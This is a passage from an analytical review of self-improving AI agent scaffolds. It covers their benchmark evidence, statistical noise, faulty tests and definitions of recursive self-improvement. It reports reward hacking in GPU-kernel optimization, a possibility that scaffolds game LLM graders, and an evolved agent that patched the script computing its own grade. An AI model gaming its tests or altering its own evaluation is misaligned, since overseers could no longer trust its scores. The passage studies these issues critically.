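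RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, had the smallest gain on the search tasks and the largest elsewhere. It restricts the search in several ways:

1. A new version may combine up to three or four edits early in the search, but only one by the end. This makes it easier to tell which edit helped.
2. Before any test, a model reads the change and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
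3. A rise in score counts as a gain only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the unchanged starting scaffold.
4. A version that uses more tokens must gain enough to justify them.
5. The improver gets a list of parts that have not helped recently, with an instruction to remove them.

The fourth rule can be written as

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta S$$

where $\Delta C$ is the relative growth in tokens and $\Delta S$ is the gain in score. In the coding experiment, each extra success in 178 runs (89 tasks, twice each) pays for 25% more tokens, on top of a basic allowance of 10%. A version with seven extra successes could therefore use up to 185% more tokens. When Xia and colleagues dropped the rules for accepting versions, tokens rose by about half and the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 41.0.

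Language models graded much of this professional work, so a scaffold could have raised its score by writing in a style those models rate highly. Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment on engineering design tasks, which simulators grade. The gain was 4.9 points on the search tasks and 4.3 on a different engineering benchmark.

In coding, the gain shrank much more outside the benchmark used for the search. With Claude Opus 4.8, RRSI raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it searched, from 74.2% to 80.2%, but on SWE-bench Verified only from 82.0% to 83.8%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.2 points on SWE-bench.

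RRSI's scaffold for professional work also uses 55% more tokens than the starting scaffold, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from the extra computation. Their baselines are other search methods and the starting scaffold, so the experiment doesn't show how much more attempts would have raised the starting scaffold's score.

### Searching on outside tasks

In *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) used no benchmark tasks in the search. They built 2,000 new tasks from public sources such as GitHub, Kaggle and the Linux kernel documentation, and removed any that closely resembled the benchmarks. They used 120 of these new tasks in each search.

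ModularRSI splits the scaffold into five modules, which run the main loop, use tools, handle new output, manage older context, and decide when to stop. It improves each module separately in three passes over the tasks. For each task, the improver compares successful and failed attempts and decides whether changing that module would have altered the result. It prioritizes changes that several tasks support. A final pass combines the modules and fixes conflicts between them.

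Wu and colleagues gave AHE and Meta-Harness the same tasks and model as ModularRSI, and 16 passes each to match its total. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, did both the editing and the tasks.

| Scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0, pass@1 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | 47.6% | 58.4% |
| Meta-Harness | 49.4% | 61.8% |
| AHE | 49.8% | 64.0% |
| All five modules edited together | 44.2% | 61.8% |
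| ModularRSI | 52.4% | 65.2% |

Longer runs do not explain the 4.9-point gain, because the average number of steps barely changed (34.7 to 35.6). The rise in pass@3 suggests that the new scaffold also solves some tasks that the old one would miss in three attempts. Still, the old scaffold solves more tasks with three attempts and a perfect judge (58.4%) than the new one does in a single attempt (52.4%).

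A search on terminal tasks also raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 73.4% to 75.8%, and a search on repository tasks raised it to 76.4%. Wu and colleagues repeated the Terminal-Bench search with two other models, which gained 5.6 and 3.7 points. Similar gains in three searches are more convincing than a gain in only one.

The published confidence intervals are less helpful. The interval for the 4.9-point gain runs from 3.4 to 9.4, and the one for Meta-Harness's 1.9-point gain runs from −0.1 to 2.2. Resampling the tasks should normally give an interval roughly centred on the estimate, and neither of these is, so the calculation may be wrong.

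These results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues less than the headlines suggest. AHE gained about two points on Terminal-Bench under Wu and colleagues' stricter conditions, and none in the 34-task test. The searches that did better were longer, drew on more tasks, ran each task two or three times per version and had stronger rules against narrow edits. Wu and colleagues' main model also started below 50%, which left more room for improvement.

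### Where rewriting the scaffold helps most

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench scores don't depend much on the scaffold, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks current models can solve. They therefore tried long games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games without instructions. It scores agents on how many levels they complete and how efficiently they do so compared with people. Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a strong scaffold for these games, and turned off its ability to update its own memory. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions.

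| What the agent could change while playing | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools that compared successive screens or kept a map of the states they had visited. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100.

The gains were smaller on five strategy and adventure games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. Scaffold changes raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. Each agent had 12 hours, including any time it spent rewriting the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3 the limit applied only to moves in the game, so it is unclear how much extra thinking went into the higher scores.

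In these experiments, the agent changed its scaffold separately for each game, and Wang and colleagues scored it on that same game, unlike in the test on held-out tasks. On EdgeBench, they used the best score from the whole period. The results are good evidence that the agent can adapt during a long task, as Live-SWE-agent does on a smaller scale, but they don't show that the finished scaffold would help with another game.

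The model also has to be good enough to use the feedback. In Zhou's experiments with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, evolved scaffolds solved nearly all the unseen levels in two parts of the puzzle game BabaIsAI, but brought no improvement on NetHack, which is much harder. In Wang and colleagues' EdgeBench runs, scaffold changes raised Claude Opus 4.8's NetHack score from 44.3 to 61.3, while GPT-5.4's fell from 50.4 to 49.0.

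Medium-difficulty tasks probably suit a search best. If an agent always succeeds or always fails, the improver cannot compare successful attempts with failed ones. Wu and colleagues tested this by running ModularRSI on two sets of tasks. It scored 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified after using the set centred on medium difficulty, and 74.2% after using a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

### Contaminated tasks and faulty tests

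Held-out tasks protect against fitting by the search, but they may have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Contamination raises the scores of both the old and new scaffolds, so comparing them with the same model cancels much of the effect, but not all, because one scaffold may be better at prompting the model to recall a known fix. Contamination also leaves fewer easy gains for a new scaffold to make. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may already have trained current models to do well on Terminal-Bench.

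A scaffold search can also bring in outside answers, for example through AHE's search for ready-made scaffolds. An agent with web access could find the solution to a task, so Wu and colleagues turned off web search for every method.

Faulty tests mark correct work as wrong. Terminal-Bench 2.1 was created to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some relied on outside software that had changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

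In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

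The audit's figure amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct solution, an agent that wrote only correct solutions would score at most about 84%. RRSI's rise from 82.0% to 83.8% is just below that limit. At scores this high, further gains may depend on matching a detail that a faulty test happens to check, or on remembering the original fix. This is much less of a concern for DGM's rise from 20% to 50%.

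Faulty tests can also lead the improver to change a scaffold that has no defect. In one record from ModularRSI, the failed program compiled and behaved just like the reference solution. The improver attributed the failure to the test and left the scaffold unchanged. A loop that used only the score could not have distinguished a faulty test from a faulty scaffold.

### How far luck can raise the best score

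Even on sound tasks, the same agent's score varies between runs. Wang and colleagues tested the unchanged starting scaffold with GPT-5.4 mini in two separate experiments and got 59.4% and 56.9%, even though each figure was an average of two runs.

If an agent solves a share $p$ of tasks in the long run, its score on $n$ randomly chosen tasks has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of

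$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half. For 50 tasks, it is then about 7 points.

Choosing the best of many versions can turn this noise into an apparent gain. Suppose a search produces 16 equally good versions whose scores have independent errors of this size. On average, the highest score will be 1.77 standard errors above the true level, or about 12 points too high. With 80 versions, it will be 17 points too high. The best score so far therefore tends to rise as the search continues, even if the versions are not improving.

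A search normally scores all its versions on the same tasks, which lowers these figures. Some tasks are easy for every version and some are impossible, so only the uncertain ones add noise. The noise can be estimated by running the same version twice. If a share $d$ of the tasks change their result, the standard error of one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

When Liu and Han repeated runs on difficult SWE-bench tasks, 13% of the results changed. At that rate, a score on 50 fixed tasks has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the highest score among 16 equally good versions would be about 6 points too high.

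SICA's best score on 50 SWE-bench tasks was 36 points above its starting score. Some of that gain may be luck, because it is the highest score among 16 versions, but subtracting 12 points would still leave a gain of 24. The final version is better evidence because nobody picked it for its score, and it scored only two points below the best.

The rises and falls along the way are harder to interpret. SICA's score went from 27% to 47% in a single step. If the system had a 50% chance of solving each task, half the results would change between identical runs. A 20-point jump would then be twice the standard error of a difference between two runs, which is not unusual in a series of this length. If only 13% of the results changed, the jump would be about four times the standard error, and the edit probably mattered. We can't tell from the published averages which case is closer to the truth. Running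 one version twice would have helped to show how much the results vary.

The smaller standard error only describes how much the result would vary if someone repeated the run on those 50 tasks, and doesn't cover the chance that the tasks are unusual. The larger one is right for predicting results on other tasks. A version may also have won because it suits the chosen tasks.

The same arithmetic shows how little a small test can detect. The difference between two versions, each run once on the same $n$ tasks, has a standard error of at least

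$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With $d$ at 13%, it takes about 580 tasks for a three-point difference to be twice its standard error. Wang and colleagues ran three models twice each on 34 tasks, so the standard error of their average difference would be about 2.5 points. Their flat result is consistent with no true gain, but it can't rule out one of up to about five points, as much as ModularRSI reported.

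Some researchers measure the noise before they search. Xia and colleagues ran RRSI's starting scaffold repeatedly and set the threshold at the difference they saw between runs. The threshold was 1.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 points on Harvey LAB, where a full evaluation contains roughly 14,000 separate judgements.

### When a reusable scaffold pays for itself

A defender of scaffold search can object that a matched budget is unfair in one respect. Parallel sampling costs five times as much on every future task, but a search is paid for once. If both methods solve the same share of tasks, the search breaks even after

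$$N = \frac{F}{c\,(k - r)}$$

tasks. Here $F$ is the cost of the search, $c$ is the cost of one attempt with the old scaffold, $k$ is the number of attempts in parallel sampling, and $r$ is the cost of an attempt with the new scaffold as a multiple of the old.

Suppose an attempt with the old scaffold costs $0.50 and the new scaffold uses 55% more tokens, as RRSI's does. One attempt with the new scaffold then costs about $1.73 less than five with the old one. At that saving per task, a $5,000 search would break even after about 2,900 tasks, and a $30 search after 18. A company that fixes thousands of bugs a month could soon recover either sum.

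The objection holds only if the new scaffold works on future tasks. In Wang and colleagues' test without access to the answers, parallel sampling scored five points higher than the evolved scaffold, so the evolved scaffold would not catch up over any number of tasks. If a scaffold gains nothing on held-out tasks, spending $F$ has only produced a different scaffold of the same quality.

Extra sampling is also costly. At $0.50 per attempt, four extra attempts cost $2 per task. If they raise the share of solved tasks by four percentage points, each additional solved task costs about $50.

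The case for an evolved scaffold is strongest when it is cheaper to run. Shah and Kathrotia calculate that the savings from their edited scaffold covered the cost of its 100 test runs in fewer than 100 tasks. That calculation excludes the cost of calls to the stronger model that wrote the edits.

The number of future tasks also depends on how long the scaffold stays useful. When Wu and colleagues moved their DeepSeek scaffold to GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-2.5, it improved Terminal-Bench scores by 2.3 and 3.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the original model. A team that changes models every few months may have to pay for a new search before the old one has recovered its cost.

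The two approaches can also work together, since an evolved scaffold can make several attempts at a task. ModularRSI's pass@3 was almost seven points higher than that of the scaffold it started from.

### A minimum protocol

A claim that a search has produced a better scaffold should meet at least these conditions:

1. Before the search, run the starting scaffold at least twice on the search tasks and record how many results change.
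2. Keep separate tasks for searching, for choosing a version and for the final test. Some of the final tasks should come from another benchmark, and all of them should have working tests.
3. Fix the number of rounds, the rule for choosing the winner and the treatment of cheating in advance.
4. Freeze the chosen scaffold before anyone opens the final test. Then run it and the starting scaffold side by side, at least three times each, and ignore the score that won it the selection.
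5. Give the starting scaffold the same number of tokens and the same feedback, for example through parallel sampling. If users won't have the tests, don't let the tests pick the answer.
6. Repeat the whole search at least three times. Rerunning one winner shows how noisy its score is, but not how often a search finds a scaffold that good.
7. Report the difference on the final tasks with its uncertainty, the tokens used per task by both scaffolds, and the full cost of the search.
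8. Test the scaffold with a second model, and turn off its new parts one at a time to see which of them matter.

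## Checking that the system has become better at improving itself

A scaffold can pass all of these checks even if the improver that produced it never got better. In that case the gains have only accumulated, with each round adding a repair to the earlier ones. The gains are recursive if some of the changes also make the improver better, so that it finds improvements the original would have missed or taken longer to find.

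### Why a rising score can't settle the question

LessWrong's glossary entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts a system that makes one improvement after another with a system that also improves its ability to improve. It claims that each step in the second kind of system yields a larger improvement than the last. If so, a graph of the scores would be enough to tell the two apart.

Suppose an agent starts at 20% and gains 10 points in the first round. If each later gain is $r$ times the one before, the score after $n$ rounds is

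$$S_n = 20 + 10 \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

When $r = 1$, the gains are constant and the score is simply $20 + 10n$.

| Round | Each gain half the last | Constant gains | Each gain 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 35% | 40% | 42% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 50% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 60% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 70% | 94.4% |

If the gains halve each round, the score approaches 40% but never reaches it. If they stay constant, it reaches 100% in round eight. If they grow, it would have to pass 100% in round six, which is impossible.

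None of these curves shows whether the improver changed. A fixed improver tends to find the easy repairs first, so its gains shrink. If the improver gets better, its gains may still shrink, only more slowly. If each gain is 70% of the last instead of half, the score levels off near 53% instead of 40%. A fixed improver's gains can also grow for a while, for example if an early repair to the agent's logs makes later faults easier to find.

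Percentage scores add another difficulty because they can't go above 100. If every round removes half of the remaining failures, a score that starts at 20% rises to 60%, 80%, 90% and then 95%. Each gain is half the previous one, as in the first column of the table, even though the system is just as good at removing failures in the fourth round as in the first.

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, have no upper limit. If they quadruple every round, the score rises from 20% to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%, so the gain per round drops from 30 points to about 4 even though the odds grow at a constant rate. Odds are still an imperfect measure, because the last few unsolved tasks may be much harder than the others, or impossible if their tests are faulty. A better method is to compare two improvers that start from the same score, as long as that score leaves plenty of room for improvement.

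### The improver-swap test

The most direct test gives the original improver and the evolved one the same job. The gain that an improver $I$ produces is

$$G(I) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(I(A, B, D))\big] - S(A)$$

Here $A$ is the starting task agent, $B$ is the budget, $D$ is the kind of task, and $S$ is the score on held-out tasks. The evolved improver is better if $G(I_{\text{new}})$ is larger than $G(I_{\text{old}})$.

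Suppose the original improver raises an agent's score from 20% to 40% over ten rounds, and an evolved improver then raises it to 50% in ten more. The evolved improver could still be better, even though its gain is only half as large, because it started with a higher-scoring agent. If the original improver had started from the same 40% agent and reached only 43%, the evolved improver would be better by seven points.

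A fair swap test needs several precautions:

1. Freeze both improvers. If the evolved one keeps editing itself, the result mixes what it had already gained with what it gains during the test.
2. Start from a task agent that neither improver has worked on. It should already give answers in the required format, or one lucky repair to the format could decide the result.
3. Use the same models and the same total budget, including the tokens that the improver itself uses. STOP's transfer test did not meet this condition.
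4. Use a domain that played no part in the evolution. An evolved improver may contain notes or tools that suit only the old tasks.
5. Repeat the whole search with each improver.

The number of repeats matters because two searches with the same improver can end with different scores. The scores from DGM's three Polyglot runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation and three searches per improver, the difference between two improvers' average scores has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a gap of less than about four points could easily be chance.

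Zhou cites a study that separates an agent's ability to write scaffold updates from its ability to benefit from them. A swap test measures the ability to write updates, because both improvers work on the same task agent.

A single swap test can show that one evolved improver beats the original. Compounding, in which better improvers produce still better ones, is a stronger claim. Testing it requires giving improvers from several generations the same starting agent and comparing how much each improves it. If their gains were 10, 14, 15 and 15 points, the improvers would have got better at first and then stopped getting better.

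### What a fixed-improver control adds

DGM includes a fixed-improver control, in which the starting agent made every edit, but no swap test. The control scored 11 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench, which is some evidence that changing the editor helped.

However, the two kinds of editor never worked on the same agent, because each built its own line of descendants. A better file-editing tool, found early, might explain the whole gap, in which case the editor improved once and then stayed the same. The control also provides little evidence about whether the system got better at choosing what to change, because o1 diagnosed the failures in both runs. And it covers only coding tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the evolved editors would be better at improving other kinds of agent.

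Some systems can edit their own improvement process, but their evaluations don't measure how much this contributes. In Zhou's Hierarchical Self-Improvement, the middle level picks an earlier scaffold to build on and writes down a hypothesis, including what result would prove it wrong. It then edits the scaffold and decides which versions to keep. The top level can rewrite this whole strategy after each round. Zhou calculates the headline gains by comparing the final scaffold with the first, so they don't show how much came from rewriting the strategy.

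### Hyperagents: an editable improver

*Hyperagents*, from March 2026, comes closest to the test described above. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent and a meta-agent, and the meta-agent can edit any part of the program, including itself. The paper's system, DGM-H, replaces the coding agents in DGM's archive with hyperagents.

The first hyperagent was deliberately simple. Its task agent called the model once and returned the answer. Its meta-agent had a command line, a file editor, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. It had a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

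The researchers ran DGM-H five times, for 100 rounds each, on paper review and robotics together. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, it wrote a reward function, the score that a simulated four-legged robot learns to maximize. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives the median score on held-out tasks.

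| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-H with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros are misleading. The researchers explain that the first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the early gain came from correcting the format. This could have affected the robotics scores too, because an agent that failed a short initial test on either task wasn't tested further on both, and got zero for the remaining tests. A fixed improver that was slow to correct the format could have missed useful information about how its agents performed on robotics.

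DGM-H scored higher than the hand-adapted DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The evolved improver was therefore about as good as the hand-adapted one. This is useful because nobody had to adapt it by hand. On the Polyglot coding tasks, DGM-H made about as much progress as the original DGM.

### Moving the improver to Olympiad grading

The researchers then measured the improvers themselves. Their measure, improvement@k or imp@k, starts with a meta-agent $M$ and a task agent $A$, and lets $M$ create up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants:

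$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^*_k) - S(A)$$

Here $A^*_k$ is the new agent with the best score on a validation set, and $S$ is the score on separate test tasks. $M$ stays frozen. For example, if the starting agent grades 30% of the test solutions correctly and $A^*_k$ grades 45% correctly, imp@k is 0.15.

They applied it to a domain that DGM-H had not used, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. An agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and gives one of four grades. The score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. From each earlier run, the researchers took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few edits, and gave its meta-agent 50 rounds. They also moved the two halves of the hyperagent separately:

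| What came from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The third row is an improver-swap test, in which the original and evolved meta-agents started from the same task agent and had the same number of rounds in a new domain. The evolved one did far better. The second row shows that transferring a better task agent wasn't enough. These results are stronger evidence of a better improver than anything in DGM's results.

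The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the starting agent again scored zero for failing to return grades in the right format. An agent that returned random but valid grades would be right about a quarter of the time. Some of the gain beyond that may be ability that the model had from the start but couldn't show. The wide interval in the second row suggests that some runs produced a working grader and others did not. The test may therefore have mainly measured how reliably an improver detects and repairs a broken output format, which is a real but narrow skill.

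A longer experiment supports this more cautious reading. When the improvers could keep editing themselves, DGM-H reached 0.610 after 200 rounds starting from the original hyperagent and 0.640 starting from the evolved ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved improvers' advantage may be mostly speed, which would still matter because each round costs money.

The improvers had the same number of rounds, but may not have used the same number of tokens. The evolved meta-agents had added a log of scores across generations and a memory of what they had tried. According to one entry, a paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers after an edit, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The next edit introduced explicit reasons for rejection. Keeping such records probably uses more tokens per round, so an improver that keeps them might get fewer rounds from the same token budget.

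The researchers also moved agents from the hand-adapted DGM to Olympiad grading, where the agents' median imp@50 was zero. This test used DGM's fixed diagnosis step, which people had written for other tasks, so the result doesn't depend on the agents alone.

One experiment started with a working agent, a published grader called ProofAutoGrader. An evolved meta-agent raised the grader's score from 0.670 to 0.700 on 100 test tasks, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search. That is a reasonable result for the grader. To tell whether the evolved meta-agent is better at improving agents than the original, one would also need to give the original the same grader and the same 200 rounds.

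DGM-H could not change the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers kept these fixed for safety, to prevent gaming and to keep runs comparable. They say their results show better improvers and transfer to a new domain, but do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE²: research on a research agent

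In July 2026, the company Weco announced AIDE², which it called the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. The fullest account is a September preprint by Srikanth and colleagues, who all work at Weco. The claim has not been peer reviewed, and Weco offers a code-optimization product based on the same AIDE method.

AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. It writes and tests new versions until it has used up a fixed dollar budget for tokens and running its programs. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The new agent replaces the current best one only if it gets a higher average score on private data.

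The tasks come from machine learning, hard combinatorial problems and agent scaffold design. Designing scaffolds is closer to the outer agent's own job than solving SWE-bench tasks is to DGM's self-editing.

During the main run, however, the outer agent never changed. It was AIDE-human, a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash and began with AIDE-0, a simplified version of an older Weco agent. In this report's terms, the main run had a fixed improver, so a higher score can't show that the improver got better.

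### What eight days of rewriting produced

The run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites. Seven in turn became the new best agent, the last at step 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE-human.

The count of seven successive improvements is weak evidence for the sustained trend that Srikanth and colleagues infer from them. If 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only because of noise, the best grade so far would still rise about four times on average. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

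One of the changes also affected the grading. A scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent, AIDE-85, contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair seems sensible, but it means a candidate's code could affect how its own private grade was calculated, and some of the rise in the grade might come from the patch.

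The external benchmarks are much better evidence, because they were not used in the selection. All the agents had the same model and the same limit on dollars or steps within each benchmark. The table includes AIDE-47, the best agent from the first half of the run, and gives one standard error for each score.

| Benchmark | AIDE-0 | AIDE-47 | AIDE-85 | AIDE-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
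| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents clearly improved on AIDE-0. Compared with AIDE-human, AIDE-85 was well ahead on ALE-Bench and roughly level on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. Its lead in weather forecasting is large but comes from a single task with three runs per agent. Weather forecasting was also the only benchmark whose type of task the search had not included.

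The comparison with two years of human work needs some care. On ALE-Bench, the simple starting agent already did as well as AIDE-human, so Weco's engineers had apparently not made their agent better at that kind of problem. Their work also went into the improver, because AIDE-human wrote all the changes. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post summarizing the July announcement, reports a gain of 0.053 on MLE-Bench when discussing the win over AIDE-human. In the preprint, AIDE-47 leads AIDE-human by only 0.022, and 0.053 is close to its lead over AIDE-0.

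Two of AIDE-85's changes probably matter most. First, AIDE-0 always builds on its best solution so far, whereas AIDE-85 switches among five general strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on the best solution, in case the current strategy has stopped helping. Second, AIDE-85 sends the model a short summary each time instead of the full history, which made the typical prompt about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. With a fixed budget in dollars, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

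Not every change did something useful. AIDE-85 has a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the external benchmarks, it never changed which solution was chosen. They also acknowledge that the evolved code is hard to interpret and may contain unused leftover code.

### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. An agent tried to make a kernel faster in an isolated test, and the researchers then put the kernel into a real training program. They counted the result as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed at least slightly faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup in the training program.

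| Agent | July figures | September figures |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE-0 | 63% | 55% |
| AIDE-47 | – | 39% |
| AIDE-85 | 34% | 32% |
| AIDE-human | 42% | 39% |

Noqta reports the July figures. Both sets of figures show a large drop from the starting agent. Each September rate is a share of 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so AIDE-85's lead over AIDE-human is about three combinations.

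The search never rewarded this directly. Selection on private scores may have favoured agents whose solutions worked outside the visible test, and AIDE-85 includes a reminder in every code-writing prompt that a private test will decide the score. But Srikanth and colleagues did not test which change caused the drop. Their definition would also count a kernel written in good faith that happened to work badly in a larger program.

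### Was the evolved agent a better improver?

Weco calls its version of the improver-swap test the ignition test. AIDE-47 was the outer agent in three runs, and AIDE-human was the outer agent in three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started with AIDE-47 as the agent to improve.

The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE-47, the evolved agent, as the improver and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE-47's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human. But Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs per agent too few to establish that this difference is real, and they claim no advantage for either agent.

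The test compares AIDE-47 with the human-built agent that had rewritten it, not with AIDE-0, so AIDE-47 could be a much better improver than AIDE-0 without the test showing it. Srikanth and colleagues also used the original set of tasks, because testing every result on the external benchmarks would have cost too much. The ignition test therefore leaves out the unseen domain that made the *Hyperagents* test informative. But it starts from an agent that already works well, so repairing the output format can't decide the result.

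### Weco's four levels

Weco published a scale for such claims a few days before it announced AIDE². iCompaas' *RSI Lab*, an outside website, quotes its definitions:

| Level | What the system must do | Weco's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Delegation | Run the whole research loop itself, but improve more slowly than with human researchers | Probably DGM, HGM and Hyperagents |
| 1: Net positive | Improve itself more efficiently than people improve it by hand | AIDE² |
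| 2: Ignition | Improve its own ability to improve itself | None |
| 3: Inflection | Make faster progress with a fixed amount of effort | None |

Level 1 also requires a fair human baseline, several successive improvements, gains on more than one benchmark and fixed budgets. These are good requirements for any claim about a scaffold search. The July announcement did not claim Level 2, and, according to Noqta, it included the statement that "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

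The levels measure different things, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Level 1 compares the system with human engineers, while Level 2 compares a new improver with an old one. A system could become a much better improver and still be slower than people. Hyperagents may be an example, since it passed a swap test that AIDE² did not, yet Weco puts it two levels below ignition.

### What counts as "recursive"

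Chen and colleagues sort the 1,250 papers they reviewed by what the system improves and by how much of the loop still needs people. They complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different aims. The word "recursive" is also used too broadly.

Srikanth and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, regardless of who does the editing. *AREX* (2026), which describes an agent for answering research questions, uses the term more broadly. After the agent produces an answer, an outer loop checks its confidence and either accepts the answer, sets a narrower question or starts again. This loop works on the answer to one question, not on the agent's code.

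An improver consists of a model and a scaffold, so a better scaffold can make it a better improver even if the model's weights stay fixed. The Olympiad test is evidence of this, though the gain was narrow. The STOP paper takes a stricter view and denies that its system is full recursive self-improvement, because the weights don't change. That view has some force, since a fixed model limits what any scaffold can achieve. Recursive improvement with new weights may have very different limits from recursive improvement without them, but that difference doesn't show that improving the scaffold isn't recursive.

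Others expect the gains to accelerate, as in the LessWrong entry. Under that definition, whether a system's self-improvement counts as recursive depends on how hard the remaining problems are. If a system became twice as good at finding improvements while they became three times as hard to find, its progress would slow down. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) treats recursive self-improvement as something that computational limits can restrict. Acceleration seems better understood as a possible result of recursive improvement than as part of its definition.

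Systems also differ in what counts as the "self". *Is there a recursive self-improvement hierarchy*, a LessWrong post, points out that recursion in programming normally means a function calling itself, whereas a self-improving program modifies itself. STOP comes close to the programming sense, since it runs an improver on that improver's own code. In AIDE²'s main run, one agent rewrote another, and the two used models from different companies. They shared a basic design, so the "self" is more a family of agents than a single program. Zhou makes the "self" somewhat easier to identify by using one model at all three levels.

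People also make many of the decisions around these loops. Jiatao Li (2026) notes that current methods mostly search within limits people have set. An expert in Der Spiegel (2026) denies that today's practice is genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which code the AI should improve and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. The first objection applies only partly to DGM-H, since its meta-agent chooses what to edit. The second still applies, because the evaluator is fixed and people chose the tasks.

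The table shows how much depends on the definition:

| Possible requirement | DGM | Hyperagents | AIDE², main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions build on earlier ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program that changes also makes later changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The evolved improver wins a swap test | No, in a test of the hand-adapted version | Yes, in one new domain | Inconclusive, in a separate test |
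| The weights change | No | No | No |
| Gains grow from round to round | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The second requirement seems the most useful minimum, because without it a better version cannot affect how the next one is made. AIDE²'s main run does not meet it, but its ignition test does whenever AIDE-47 is the outer agent.

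## What scaffold results say about AI speeding up AI development

The experiments so far improve individual agents. A larger question is whether such agents could speed up the development of AI itself. The argument that this would be dangerous is a chain of four steps:

1. Better scaffolds turn existing models into better research agents.
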